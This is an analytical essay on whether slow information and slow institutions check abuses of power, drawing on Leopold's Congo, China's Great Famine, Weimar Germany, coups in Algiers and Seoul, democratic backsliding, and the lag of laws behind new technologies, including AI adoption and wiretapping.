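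Slow messages can't explain any of this, since a reporter in Chicago could telephone Springfield, the Illinois capital, at any time in those years. Distance made people less interested in state government, and newspapers had less reason to pay for coverage that few readers wanted. Campaign contributions were about 30 percent higher where the capital was one standard deviation more isolated, so distance seems to have discouraged voters more than donors. Some of the people who argued over where to put state capitals had hoped that a remote one would be safer from special interests.

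### The Congo Free State, 1885 to 1908

In July 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium became the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory of 2.3 million square kilometres in central Africa. He held it personally, so Belgium's parliament did not govern it. His agents and the companies he licensed forced Congolese people to gather rubber, and they killed, mutilated or took hostage many of those who resisted or gathered too little. The victims knew about the abuses from the start but had no way to remove Leopold, so the news had to reach Belgium's parliament or the governments that had recognised his rule.

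| Date | Event | Time since July 1885 |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | George Washington Williams publishes an open letter to Leopold | about 5 years |
| August 1903 | Britain sends a protest to the other powers | 18 years |
| December 1903 | Roger Casement submits his report | 18 years, 5 months |
| February 1904 | Britain publishes the report | 18 years, 7 months |
| November 1905 | A commission of inquiry publishes its findings | 20 years, 4 months |
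| November 1908 | Belgium annexes the Congo | 23 years, 4 months |

Williams was an American historian and minister who had admired Leopold before he visited the Congo and saw how the state treated people. He died in 1891, the year after his letter. *Europe and Africa*, an older history, says that matters "dragged on" until 1903, when missionaries' reports, Casement's investigations and public opinion forced Britain to act. The House of Commons demanded action, and in August the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, sent a despatch for the governments that had signed the Berlin Act, the 1885 treaty on trade and colonisation in Africa. He complained of cruelty and of trade monopolies that broke the treaty, so Britain had a commercial reason to protest as well as a humanitarian one.

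Casement, the British consul, had set out for the rubber districts in July, as *The Three Lives of the Casement Report* recounts, and he had written his report by 11 December. So a trusted official needed only about five months to collect the evidence and get it to London. The Foreign Office then tried to weaken the report, according to The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold's Congo*, but Casement gave interviews to the press. In 1904 he helped the campaigner E. D. Morel found the Congo Reform Association, which publicised the abuses in Britain and abroad.

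How much of the 23 years can be blamed on slow news depends on which document counts as the exposure. If it was Williams's letter, the news took about five years to get out and governments took another 18 to end Leopold's rule. If it was Casement's published report, the news took more than 18 years and the response less than five. The first count is closer to the truth, because Parliament and the Foreign Office acted in 1903, before they had Casement's findings. Still, a king could dismiss one traveller's letter more easily than a consul's report, and the violence grew worse with the rubber boom of the 1890s, after Williams had left.

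On either count, faster ships would have saved a few weeks. An official witness in the 1890s might have saved years, if a government had wanted to send one. Even after the commission of inquiry published its findings, Belgium took three more years to annex the territory. Annexation then replaced Leopold's rule with that of a parliament the Congolese did not elect.

### A famine with enough food

Leopold benefited from other people's ignorance, but in China between 1959 and 1961, the government's own lack of information helped turn a fall in food production into one of the worst famines in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of 16.5 to 45 million rural deaths. Yet in 1959 the country produced almost three times as much food as its population needed to survive, according to an earlier version of the paper. Rural death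 rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Their explanation is the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota based on its expected harvest, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust the quotas when the actual harvest differed.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could cause the worst hunger in the most productive regions. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of grain to survive. The government expects one to produce 200 and the other 120, and it plans to leave each with 110, so it sets quotas of 90 and 10. If both harvests then come in 20 percent low, the regions produce 160 and 96. After handing over their quotas, the more productive region keeps 70 and the other keeps 86, so both go hungry and the more productive region suffers more. A government that knew the real harvests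 could have fed both regions and still had 56 units left for the cities.

In Ahmed and Stasavage's model, rulers who are unsure of the harvest have to bargain. When the Chinese state was unsure, it could instead take a fixed quota whether or not enough was left. A ruler's ignorance protects people only if they can refuse a demand based on a wrong guess.

The government was also probably partly to blame for the bad information it received. Local officials had strong reasons to exaggerate their harvests. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the government's economic campaign in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him. Officials who had seen this were less likely to send bad news to Beijing, and better roads and telephones would not have changed that.

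### Do elections and newspapers prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a country with regular elections and a relatively free press is very unlikely to suffer a major famine. Newspapers tell the government where people are starving and tell voters whether the government is doing anything about it. During the Great Leap Forward famine, China's leaders had no such reports and no fear of losing an election.

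Sen's main comparison was with India. British administrators there wrote Famine Codes from 1880, which told local officials to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices and to respond with relief. India still had major famines in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. After independence in 1947 it had none on that scale, although droughts and floods continued. Sen argued that the codes had not been enough without an electorate that could punish officials for ignoring them.

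But India and China differed in many other ways, and so did India before and after 1947. Besley and Burgess, in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, therefore compared 16 Indian states with one another between 1958 and 1992. Their theory starts with a politician who helps disaster victims only if it wins votes. The share of poor voters who find out that the politician helped is

s = βp + (1 − β)q

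where β is the share whom the disaster hits, p is the chance that a victim learns of the help, and q is the chance that someone else does. Victims can see the help for themselves, but everyone else depends on the news.

In an invented example, a flood hits 10 percent of poor voters, and 80 percent of the victims learn of the relief. If only 10 percent of the other poor voters hear about it, 17 percent of all poor voters know. If newspapers raise the share of non-victims who know to 50 percent, the total rises to 53 percent. Most of the political reward for helping victims thus comes from people who were not victims but might be next time.

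The Indian data fit this. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1 percent more food through its public system, and a state with higher circulation than three-quarters of the sample distributed about 2.3 percent more. States with more newspapers also spent more on relief after floods. The effect came from newspapers in regional languages; those in English and Hindi made no measurable difference. This makes it less likely that newspapers were simply a sign of a richer or better educated state, and average income had no clear effect of its own. Food distribution was also about 15 percent higher in election years and the years before them, as one would expect if politicians were responding to voters.

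States with many newspaper readers may still have differed from other states in ways the study did not measure. Besley and Burgess tried to rule this out by using newspaper ownership to predict circulation, because party-owned papers tended to sell fewer copies. The results held up. But the method assumes that ownership affects relief only through circulation, and states where parties own more of the press may well have different politics too, which could affect relief directly.

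Some critics of Sen object that hunger can kill on a large scale without a famine. Chronic undernourishment is rarely newsworthy, and Sen acknowledged that India had done much worse at preventing it than at preventing famine. Besley and Burgess similarly found that neither food distribution nor disaster relief was related to a state's poverty rate, so the programmes protected people more from sudden shocks than from poverty.

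Others point out that people starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these were not major famines or that the democracies were not working properly, but if a famine is taken as proof that a democracy was not working, no evidence could count against the claim. Ireland in the 1840s is harder for them to explain. British newspapers reported the famine at length and Ireland elected members of Parliament, yet about a million people died. Most British voters did not have to fear being next, so the incentive in Besley and Burgess's model was weak.

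### Which way the information travelled

Evidence about slow information points both ways because the phrase covers information going to different people for different purposes.

| Direction | Cases | Effect when information was slow, scarce or ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler to distant officials | Spanish and British colonies | The capital lost power to people on the spot |
| Subjects to a ruler who wanted to tax them | Early councils | Subjects could bargain for a share in decisions |
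| Subjects to a ruler who could have helped them | Chinese famine, Qing petitions | People starved, or corrupt officials escaped punishment |
| Government to an assembly | European states, 1250 to 1800 | Assemblies met less often and oversaw less spending |
| Government to voters | US state capitals, Indian states | More corruption, and less relief after disasters |
| Victims to foreign governments and their publics | Congo Free State | Leopold kept control for 23 years |

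Only the first two rows show slow information restraining a ruler, and in the first it often left local people at the mercy of a governor. In the other rows, it helped those who abused power or kept help from arriving. The same kind of information can also both protect people and free a ruler from restraint. Accurate harvest figures could have saved lives in China in 1959, but similar figures would have let a medieval king tax his subjects without calling a council.

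## Can slow institutions stop a fast seizure of power?

News of an abuse helps only if someone who hears it can stop the abuse. In a constitutional state, that job usually falls to legislatures and courts, which take weeks to do what soldiers can do overnight. But these institutions can also refuse to cooperate, and past attempts to seize power suggest that refusal has mattered more than delay.

### Veto players

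The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known theory of how institutions block change. Tsebelis (1995), *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The American constitution creates three veto players: the president, the House and the Senate. In a coalition government, each party is a veto player. Large changes are harder when there are more veto players, when their aims are further apart and when each one is more united internally.

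Suppose a policy can take any value from 0 to 10 and now stands at 4. Each player accepts any change that brings the policy closer to the value that player wants. A president who wants 7 will accept anything between 4 and 10. If a chamber that wants 5 must also agree, only values between 4 and 6 can pass. Adding a court that wants 6 makes no difference, because it accepts everything between 4 and 8. A second chamber that wants 3 would block every change, because it accepts only values between 2 and 4.

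The court in this example is what Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls "absorbed". Its aims lie between those of the other players, so its veto adds nothing. In France, President François Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government, which then had to pass the same measures through parliament as laws. A president from the government's own side would presumably have signed. Someone seizing power therefore need not abolish a court or a senate, because filling it with supporters has the same effect and attracts less attention.

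Delay can sometimes amount to a veto. The British House of Lords could only delay bills, but Tsebelis cites cases in which it delayed them until an election, after which governments dropped them. This tactic depends on the government holding an election it might lose, so it wouldn't stop a government that had no intention of holding one.

Like other friction, a veto can protect a bad status quo as well as a good one. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) gives white minority rule in South Africa as an example. Tsebelis also warns that a military regime may replace a presidential system that cannot solve its problems. His theory describes lawful change, whereas a usurper may ignore a veto, which then stops him only if soldiers and officials refuse to help override it.

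### Germany, January 1933 to August 1934

Germany's Weimar Republic had many veto players, but Adolf Hitler got past all of them in eighteen months. The president appointed the chancellor, parliament (the Reichstag) could vote the chancellor out, and changing the constitution took a two-thirds majority. The states had their own governments and police, as well as a chamber in Berlin.

Deadlock had already weakened Germany's institutions before the Nazis took power. From July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag, so the other parties could not form a majority. Governments relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president, Paul von Hindenburg, rule by emergency decree. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty decrees.

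| Date | Day | Step | Friction that failed | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | 0 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor | The president's power to refuse | Consent |
| 28 February 1933 | 29 | Reichstag Fire Decree suspends civil liberties | Courts, the press and the Reichstag's power to cancel decrees | Speed, with the president's consent |
| 5–10 March 1933 | 34–39 | Nazis take over the remaining state governments | Federalism | Coercion |
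| 23 March 1933 | 52 | Enabling Act lets the cabinet make laws alone | The two-thirds majority | Coercion and consent |
| 14 July 1933 | 165 | A law bans every party except the Nazis | Organised opposition | Coercion |
| 1–2 August 1934 | 548–549 | Hitler combines the offices of chancellor and president | A head of state who could dismiss the chancellor | Speed, with the army's consent |

Hindenburg's conservative advisers persuaded him to appoint Hitler chancellor because they expected to control Hitler through their majority in the cabinet. Only two of the other ministers were Nazis.

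Speed mattered most on 28 February 1933, the day after an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building, when Hindenburg signed a decree that let the police hold people without trial and let the national government take over the states. Under the constitution, a simple majority of the Reichstag could cancel such a decree. But Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, and the new one did not meet until 21 March. By then the police had arrested thousands of Communists, and the Nazis and their nationalist allies had won 340 of the 647 seats, so the decree's opponents lacked the majority they needed to cancel it.

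The Enabling Act let the cabinet pass laws without the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. For the act to pass, two-thirds of the members had to attend, and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. All 81 Communists were under arrest or in hiding, 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also absent, and Nazi stormtroopers surrounded the building. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only Social Democrats voting against it.

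Either the arrests or the Catholic Centre Party's support would have been enough to pass the Enabling Act without the other, though only narrowly. If all 647 members had attended and every Communist and Social Democrat had voted no, the 444 votes in favour would still have exceeded the 432 needed. Those votes included 72 from the Centre, which Hitler had won over partly with promises about the rights of the churches, and in a full chamber the act would have failed without them. With the Communists and 26 Social Democrats absent, however, the government could have lost the Centre's votes and still had 372 of 538, just over two-thirds. The Centre's members also voted in a building full of stormtroopers, and nobody can say how they would have voted elsewhere.

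The German government outlawed the Social Democrats in June 1933, and most of the other parties dissolved themselves under pressure. Few were left by 14 July, when a new law banned all parties except the Nazi Party.

The Enabling Act protected the president's rights. But on 1 August 1934, with President Hindenburg dying, the cabinet passed a law to merge his office with Hitler's. Hindenburg died the next day, and the armed forces immediately began swearing an oath to Hitler personally. Their commanders could have refused, but they had reason to be satisfied with Hitler. A month earlier, he had ordered the murder of the leaders of the stormtroopers, whom the army regarded as a rival.

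Fifty-two days passed between Hitler's appointment and the Enabling Act, which was long enough for everybody in German politics to see what was happening. More time would probably not have helped much, because most of the people who held a veto agreed to what Hitler wanted, and those who would have refused were in prison, in hiding or outvoted.

### Emergency powers

Article 48 was a deliberate exception to rules designed to slow the use of power. Most constitutions contain something similar, because a legislature may be too slow to deal with an invasion or an earthquake. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) tested whether emergency powers endanger democracy, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016.

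Lührmann and Rooney combined records of declared emergencies with the Varieties of Democracy data, for which more than 3,000 experts assess democracy in each country. According to their summary for Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the data contain 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. After allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality, they found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have started to decline in a given year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 7 in 100. The estimate in their first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), was 59 percent, so its size depends a good deal on how they did the analysis.

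It is harder to tell whether the emergency caused the decline. A leader who already means to dismantle democracy has a reason to declare an emergency, and a war or an economic collapse could cause both the emergency and the decline. The title of the first version compares a state of emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But Turkish democracy had been weakening for years, and Erdoğan might have found another way to do some of this.

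Natural disasters partly avoid this problem, because a president can't cause one. *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, describes research that found repeated disasters can lead to democratic decline, mainly through emergency measures that prove difficult to reverse. That supports the idea that emergency powers themselves do some harm, although disasters also strain governments in other ways.

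Leaders can, however, create other kinds of emergency. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examined 147 constitutions and found that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict. To separate cause from effect, it used each constitution's specificity to predict the strength of its emergency powers.

Giving another body a veto may not solve this. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations were unlawful, and that unlawful ones were more likely where a second chamber had to approve them. Leaders who expect the chamber to refuse may declare an emergency without asking. A longer list of requirements may also just give governments more rules to break, in which case the finding is little evidence of whether the second chamber restrains anyone.

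### Why officers join a coup

Officers attempting a coup must take the rest of the army into account, even if they ignore every veto in the constitution. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one. In his account, officers want to be on the winning side. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he adds that their primary consideration is to avoid a civil war.

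An example with invented numbers shows why expectations can outweigh loyalty. Suppose an officer loses 10 points by ending up on the losing side and gains 2 by supporting the side they prefer. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds, which one officer's choice hardly affects. An officer who prefers the government can expect −10(1 − p) points from joining the coup and 2 − 10p from opposing it, so joining is better whenever p is above 0.6. For an officer who prefers the plotters, the threshold is 0.4. Both kinds of officer therefore join if everyone thinks the coup has a 70 percent chance of success, and neither joins if everyone thinks the chance is 30 percent.

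This is why plotters try to capture the radio station. A broadcast creates common knowledge because each officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too, whereas a private message changes only what one officer thinks. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review of the book in Australian Outlook. The plotters may be bluffing when they announce that the army is behind them, but the announcement comes true if enough officers believe it. Singh also found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which makes sense if their claims to control the army are easier to believe.

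Critics have pointed to plotters who held the broadcasters and still lost, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* gives the 2016 Turkish coup attempt as an example. A defender of Singh could answer that the plotters never silenced their opponents, since Erdoğan appeared on a private television channel by video call and urged people to go out into the streets. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any failed coup can be described afterwards as one that failed to convince people.

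Failed coups may also protect a government later. In the formal model from *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers want to rebel only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows that it is relatively strong. Officers may then not rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to.

### Algiers and Seoul

In April 1961, a group of retired French generals led by Maurice Challe tried to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. French voters had approved self-determination for the territory by about three to one in January. On the night of 21 April, paratroopers loyal to the generals took over Algiers, including its radio station.

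De Gaulle replied on the evening of 23 April, in uniform, on radio and television. He mocked the generals as a handful of retired officers and forbade every soldier to obey them. Many conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, so the generals could not block the speech by holding the local station. Each conscript now knew that the others had the same order from the president, and many refused to cooperate with rebel officers. The coup collapsed by 26 April, with one soldier dead. The speech was probably not the only reason, because some senior commanders had already refused to join and others were waiting to see who would win. But according to Singh's theory, a broadcast should sway the officers who were waiting.

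De Gaulle had also taken emergency powers on 23 April, under Article 16 of the French constitution. He kept them until the end of September, five months after the coup ended.

In South Korea, the president himself tried to seize power. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. His opponents controlled the National Assembly. The decree that followed banned political activity and put the media under military control. Soldiers landed at the Assembly by helicopter, while police blockaded the grounds. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. At 01:02 the next morning, the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to demand it. Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law at 04:30.

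| Date | Event | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2024, 01:02 | The Assembly votes to end martial law | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 4 December 2024, 04:30 | The cabinet lifts it | 6 hours |
| 7 December 2024 | The first impeachment vote fails for lack of a quorum | 4 days |
| 14 December 2024 | The Assembly impeaches and suspends Yoon | 11 days |
| 4 April 2025 | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon from office | 4 months |
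| 19 February 2026 | A district court gives Yoon a life sentence for insurrection | 14 months |
| 9 July 2026 | The Supreme Court upholds a separate seven-year sentence | 19 months |

The law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, but this safeguard failed completely. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon called in 11 ministers shortly before the broadcast, and that several later testified that he had told them of his decision rather than asked for their views. When Yoon had raised the idea of martial law at a dinner in March 2024, his defence minister objected. By September Yoon had moved that minister to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, an old acquaintance from school. In Tsebelis's terms, the defence ministry had been absorbed. At his confirmation hearing, Kim Yong-hyun had dismissed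 talk of martial law as out of date and asked whether the military would even follow such an order.

Much of the military followed Yoon's orders without enthusiasm. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*, Yoon told a commander to break down the doors of the National Assembly and drag the members out, and some members had to climb a wall to get in. The court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

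The soldiers in Seoul had a harder choice than the conscripts in Algeria. De Gaulle, the lawful president, told his troops to disobey the rebels, whereas a Korean soldier who refused orders was disobeying the president. The public vote at 01:02 made refusing easier, because it showed every soldier and official at once that the Assembly had rejected the order. Yoon had also alerted his opponents by announcing martial law on live television, and they reached the Assembly before he could close it.

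Weimar Germany's Reichstag could also cancel an emergency decree by majority vote, but Hindenburg had dissolved it four weeks before he signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. A South Korean president has no power to dissolve the Assembly. This kind of check protects people only if legislators can meet within hours. Even then, a better-prepared president could easily stop 300 people from gathering in one building, so the Korean result doesn't prove that the rule is reliable.

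The slower institutions punished Yoon but did not stop him. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and Yoon's party boycotted the first vote, so he kept command of the armed forces for another week. *Fate sealed* reports that the Constitutional Court then took 111 days to remove him. A high threshold and a careful trial protect an innocent president from a hasty legislature, but they can also leave a dangerous president in office.

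Yoon's most serious case is still open. The judge who sentenced him to life found that he had tried to seize the Assembly, arrest opponents and establish unchecked power indefinitely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years. Yoon says he only wanted to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) gives 26 January 2027 as the date of the appeal ruling. In another case, courts convicted Yoon over drones sent to Pyongyang around October 2024, which prosecutors said were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeal court cut that sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's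 *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The case is close to what one would expect from research on emergency powers and conflict.

Friction may also have helped cause the crisis. The Assembly had brought 22 impeachment motions against officials since Yoon took office, and he had refused to sign several of its bills. The Constitutional Court found that neither side was solely to blame for this conflict and that it fell far short of justifying martial law. But it was the kind of deadlock, between veto players with widely different preferences, that Tsebelis expects to endanger presidential systems.

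### When each step looks small

Sudden seizures of power have become a less common way for democracies to fail. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) found that classic coups, seizures by sitting executives and blatant election-day fraud had all declined since the Cold War. A more common danger is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, usually through legal channels such as legislatures, courts and referendums. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) similarly distinguishes a rapid collapse into authoritarian rule from a gradual decay of elections, free speech and the rule of law.

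Delay is a weaker defence against gradual erosion. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that organising mass resistance would do a country's citizens 20 points of harm, and that a complete seizure of power would do them 50. They would resist a coup. But if a leader reached the same result in ten steps that each did 5 points of harm, no single step would be worth resisting, even with a compulsory pause of a month before each one. People would have to judge each step by where the series was heading, which is much easier to dispute. Resistance may also become harder as the leader gains control of courts and broadcasters.

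Haggard and Kaufman (2021) reached a similar conclusion from sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*. Small abuses divide and disorient the opposition, because some people want to fight each one and others think that would be an overreaction. Polarization and control of the legislature also help the leader. The order of events also fits the theory of veto players. In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues studied 69 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2021 and found that decline tends to start with the institutions inside the state that hold a government to account, such as legislatures and courts.

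Courts can rule against a government too late to fully undo what it has done, as happened in Hungary. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament with just over half the vote, which let it change the constitution without anyone else's agreement. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, starting in January 2012, which removed a large share of the country's senior judges at once. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck the change down that July, and the European Union's top court ruled against it in November. By then the government had replaced many of the judges, and those who came back had no right to recover senior positions that had been filled.

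## How long do laws take to catch up with new powers?

Hungary's courts ruled too late, but they had rules to apply because governments have been forcing judges to retire for a long time. A new technology, however, can give police or rulers a power that no law mentions. Institutional absorption, the process by which laws, courts, agencies and customs adjust to such a change, can be slow in two ways. Organisations get little power from a tool until they have trained people to use it and reorganised their work around it. Meanwhile, legislators and judges may not have decided who is allowed to use the tool, or for what.

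People are exposed in the period between these two adjustments. If a police force takes ten years to learn to use a new device well and the law takes 25 years to regulate it, the police have 15 years of effective, unregulated use. If they learn in two years and the law still takes 25, they have 23. Slow regulation does little harm when the police take even longer to learn to use the device well.

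### Why the law falls behind

The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that material culture, such as tools and machines, usually changes before the laws, customs and beliefs needed to live with it. He called this delay "cultural lag". One of his examples was industrial accidents. In the late nineteenth century, machinery injured large numbers of American workers, but an injured worker who wanted compensation generally had to prove in court that the employer was at fault. American states began to replace this system with automatic compensation only around 1910. Germany had done so in 1884 with much the same machines, so technology alone did not determine the length of the lag. In New York, the state's highest court prolonged the lag by striking down a compulsory compensation law in 1911, a year after the legislature passed it.

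Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction. His example was enclosure in Tudor England, when landlords fenced off open fields and common land, often to graze sheep. The Crown tried to restrain them for about 150 years. Many historians considered its efforts futile because enclosure went ahead anyway, but Polanyi replied that slowing it was an achievement, since it gave people who had lost their land more time to find another living. Here a strong monarchy slowed the landlords, so a ruler's power to obstruct can sometimes protect people from other powerful groups.

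*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, explains why it is difficult for legislators to avoid the lag by acting earlier. When a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows what harm it will do. In the 1900s, for example, a British royal commission on motor cars thought that the most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that governments should favour technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, instead of relying on better predictions. Controlling a technology is even harder when it is a tool of power, because it may strengthen the people who would have to give it up. A police chief with recordings of legislators could use them to resist regulation.

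The political theorist William Scheuerman thinks that rapid change also shifts power between the branches of government. *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) notes that traditional liberal theory expected legislatures to deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, courts to judge past acts, and executives to deal with the present. When the economy and technology change quickly, statutes soon go out of date. Legislatures then tend to give the executive wide discretion to update the rules, or leave a gap that the executive fills.

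The German and South Korean cases only partly support this argument. Weimar Germany relied on emergency decrees mainly because its parties were deadlocked, not because events moved too fast for the Reichstag, and South Korea's National Assembly rejected martial law within hours. A legislature can evidently act quickly on a yes-or-no question, but writing rules for an unfamiliar technology takes much longer.

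### How quickly do organisations adopt new tools?

Historically, new technologies have spread slowly. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this research to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of this fall may be an artefact, since lags as long as 50 years can't yet be observed for technologies invented after 2000.

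A country can also adopt a technology without using it heavily. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do. But both studies measure whole countries, most of which did not invent the technologies they adopted. We can infer little from these averages about how quickly one determined police force or company could put a new tool to use.

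In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will also take decades to transform the economy. They see limits on how fast AI methods can be invented, turned into useful products and adopted. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is safety. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use, partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

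Organisations also have to change how they work. American factories saw little gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned buildings, jobs and training around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

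Those figures are now old, and so is the essay's claim that unreliability was a major barrier to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the most advanced models as expert at solving complex, multistep problems independently. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because organisations would still need time to adapt.

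Several replies question how far this reasoning extends. *AI is not normal technology*, posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it an ordinary technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether companies could develop very capable AI entirely in the laboratory. If they could, they would not need the slow process of learning from real workplaces that held back self-driving cars. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, argues that even if the most dramatic effects are far away, this gives no reason to delay laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

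The argument is also weaker for the misuse of power than for the economy. Hospitals adopt new tools cautiously because mistakes hurt patients and bring lawsuits. A secret police force that arrests the wrong people may face no penalty, so it can use a tool that makes too many mistakes for a hospital. Slow adoption across an economy also offers little protection if an organisation can misuse the technology by itself.

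### Wiretapping, 1928 to 1968

The United States took a long time to regulate wiretapping, even though the technology was simple. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the Supreme Court first ruled on police wiretaps 52 years later. The case concerned Roy Olmstead, who ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped eight telephones without a warrant, although wiretapping was a crime in Washington State. At least six agents listened in for nearly five months and produced 775 typed pages of notes.

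In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court upheld convictions based on wiretap evidence by five votes to four. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but Chief Justice Taft wrote that listening to a telephone line was neither a search nor a seizure, since the agents had not entered the defendants' property or taken anything. He added that Congress could pass a law to keep such evidence out of court. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, argued that the Constitution had to cover new ways of invading privacy. He predicted that the government would one day be able to reproduce papers in court without removing them from their drawers.

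In 1934 Congress prohibited people from intercepting a message and divulging it without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court held in 1937 that the law applied to federal agents and barred their wiretap evidence from trials. But the Justice Department interpreted the law as allowing agents to listen as long as what they heard stayed within the government. President Franklin Roosevelt authorised wiretaps on people suspected of subversion in 1940, and Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on Martin Luther King Jr. in 1963. The law protected defendants, who could object in court, much better than people who never learned that the government was listening.

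The Supreme Court abandoned Olmstead's reasoning in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz placing illegal bets. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the agents had not entered the booth, because the Fourth Amendment protects people and not just places. Six months later, in June 1968, Congress passed a statute requiring police to get a judge's order before tapping telephones in criminal investigations. The statute left open when the president could order taps for national security. The Court required warrants for domestic security cases in 1972, and Congress set up a special court for foreign intelligence in 1978.

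Forty years passed between Olmstead and the 1968 statute, mostly because legislators struggled to agree, rather than because they were slow to understand telephones. They argued over wiretapping bills for much of that time, with some wanting to ban the practice and others wanting to authorise it. The difficulty of getting agreement also makes it hard to pass bad laws.

### What it costs to follow someone

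The police also began to track people with electronic devices, and the courts again took decades to respond. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers had hidden a radio transmitter, or beeper, in a container of chloroform and followed it to a suspect's cabin. The Supreme Court held that they needed no warrant, because anyone can watch a car on a public road. It left open whether different rules might apply if the police could watch any citizen around the clock. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it ruled that monitoring a beeper inside a private home was a search.

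Round-the-clock tracking of ordinary people was not a practical threat in 1983 because a beeper's signal carried only a few miles and agents had to follow it by car. Bankston and Soltani estimated the cost of each tracking method, including staff time, fuel and service fees but not equipment purchases or analysis of the results.

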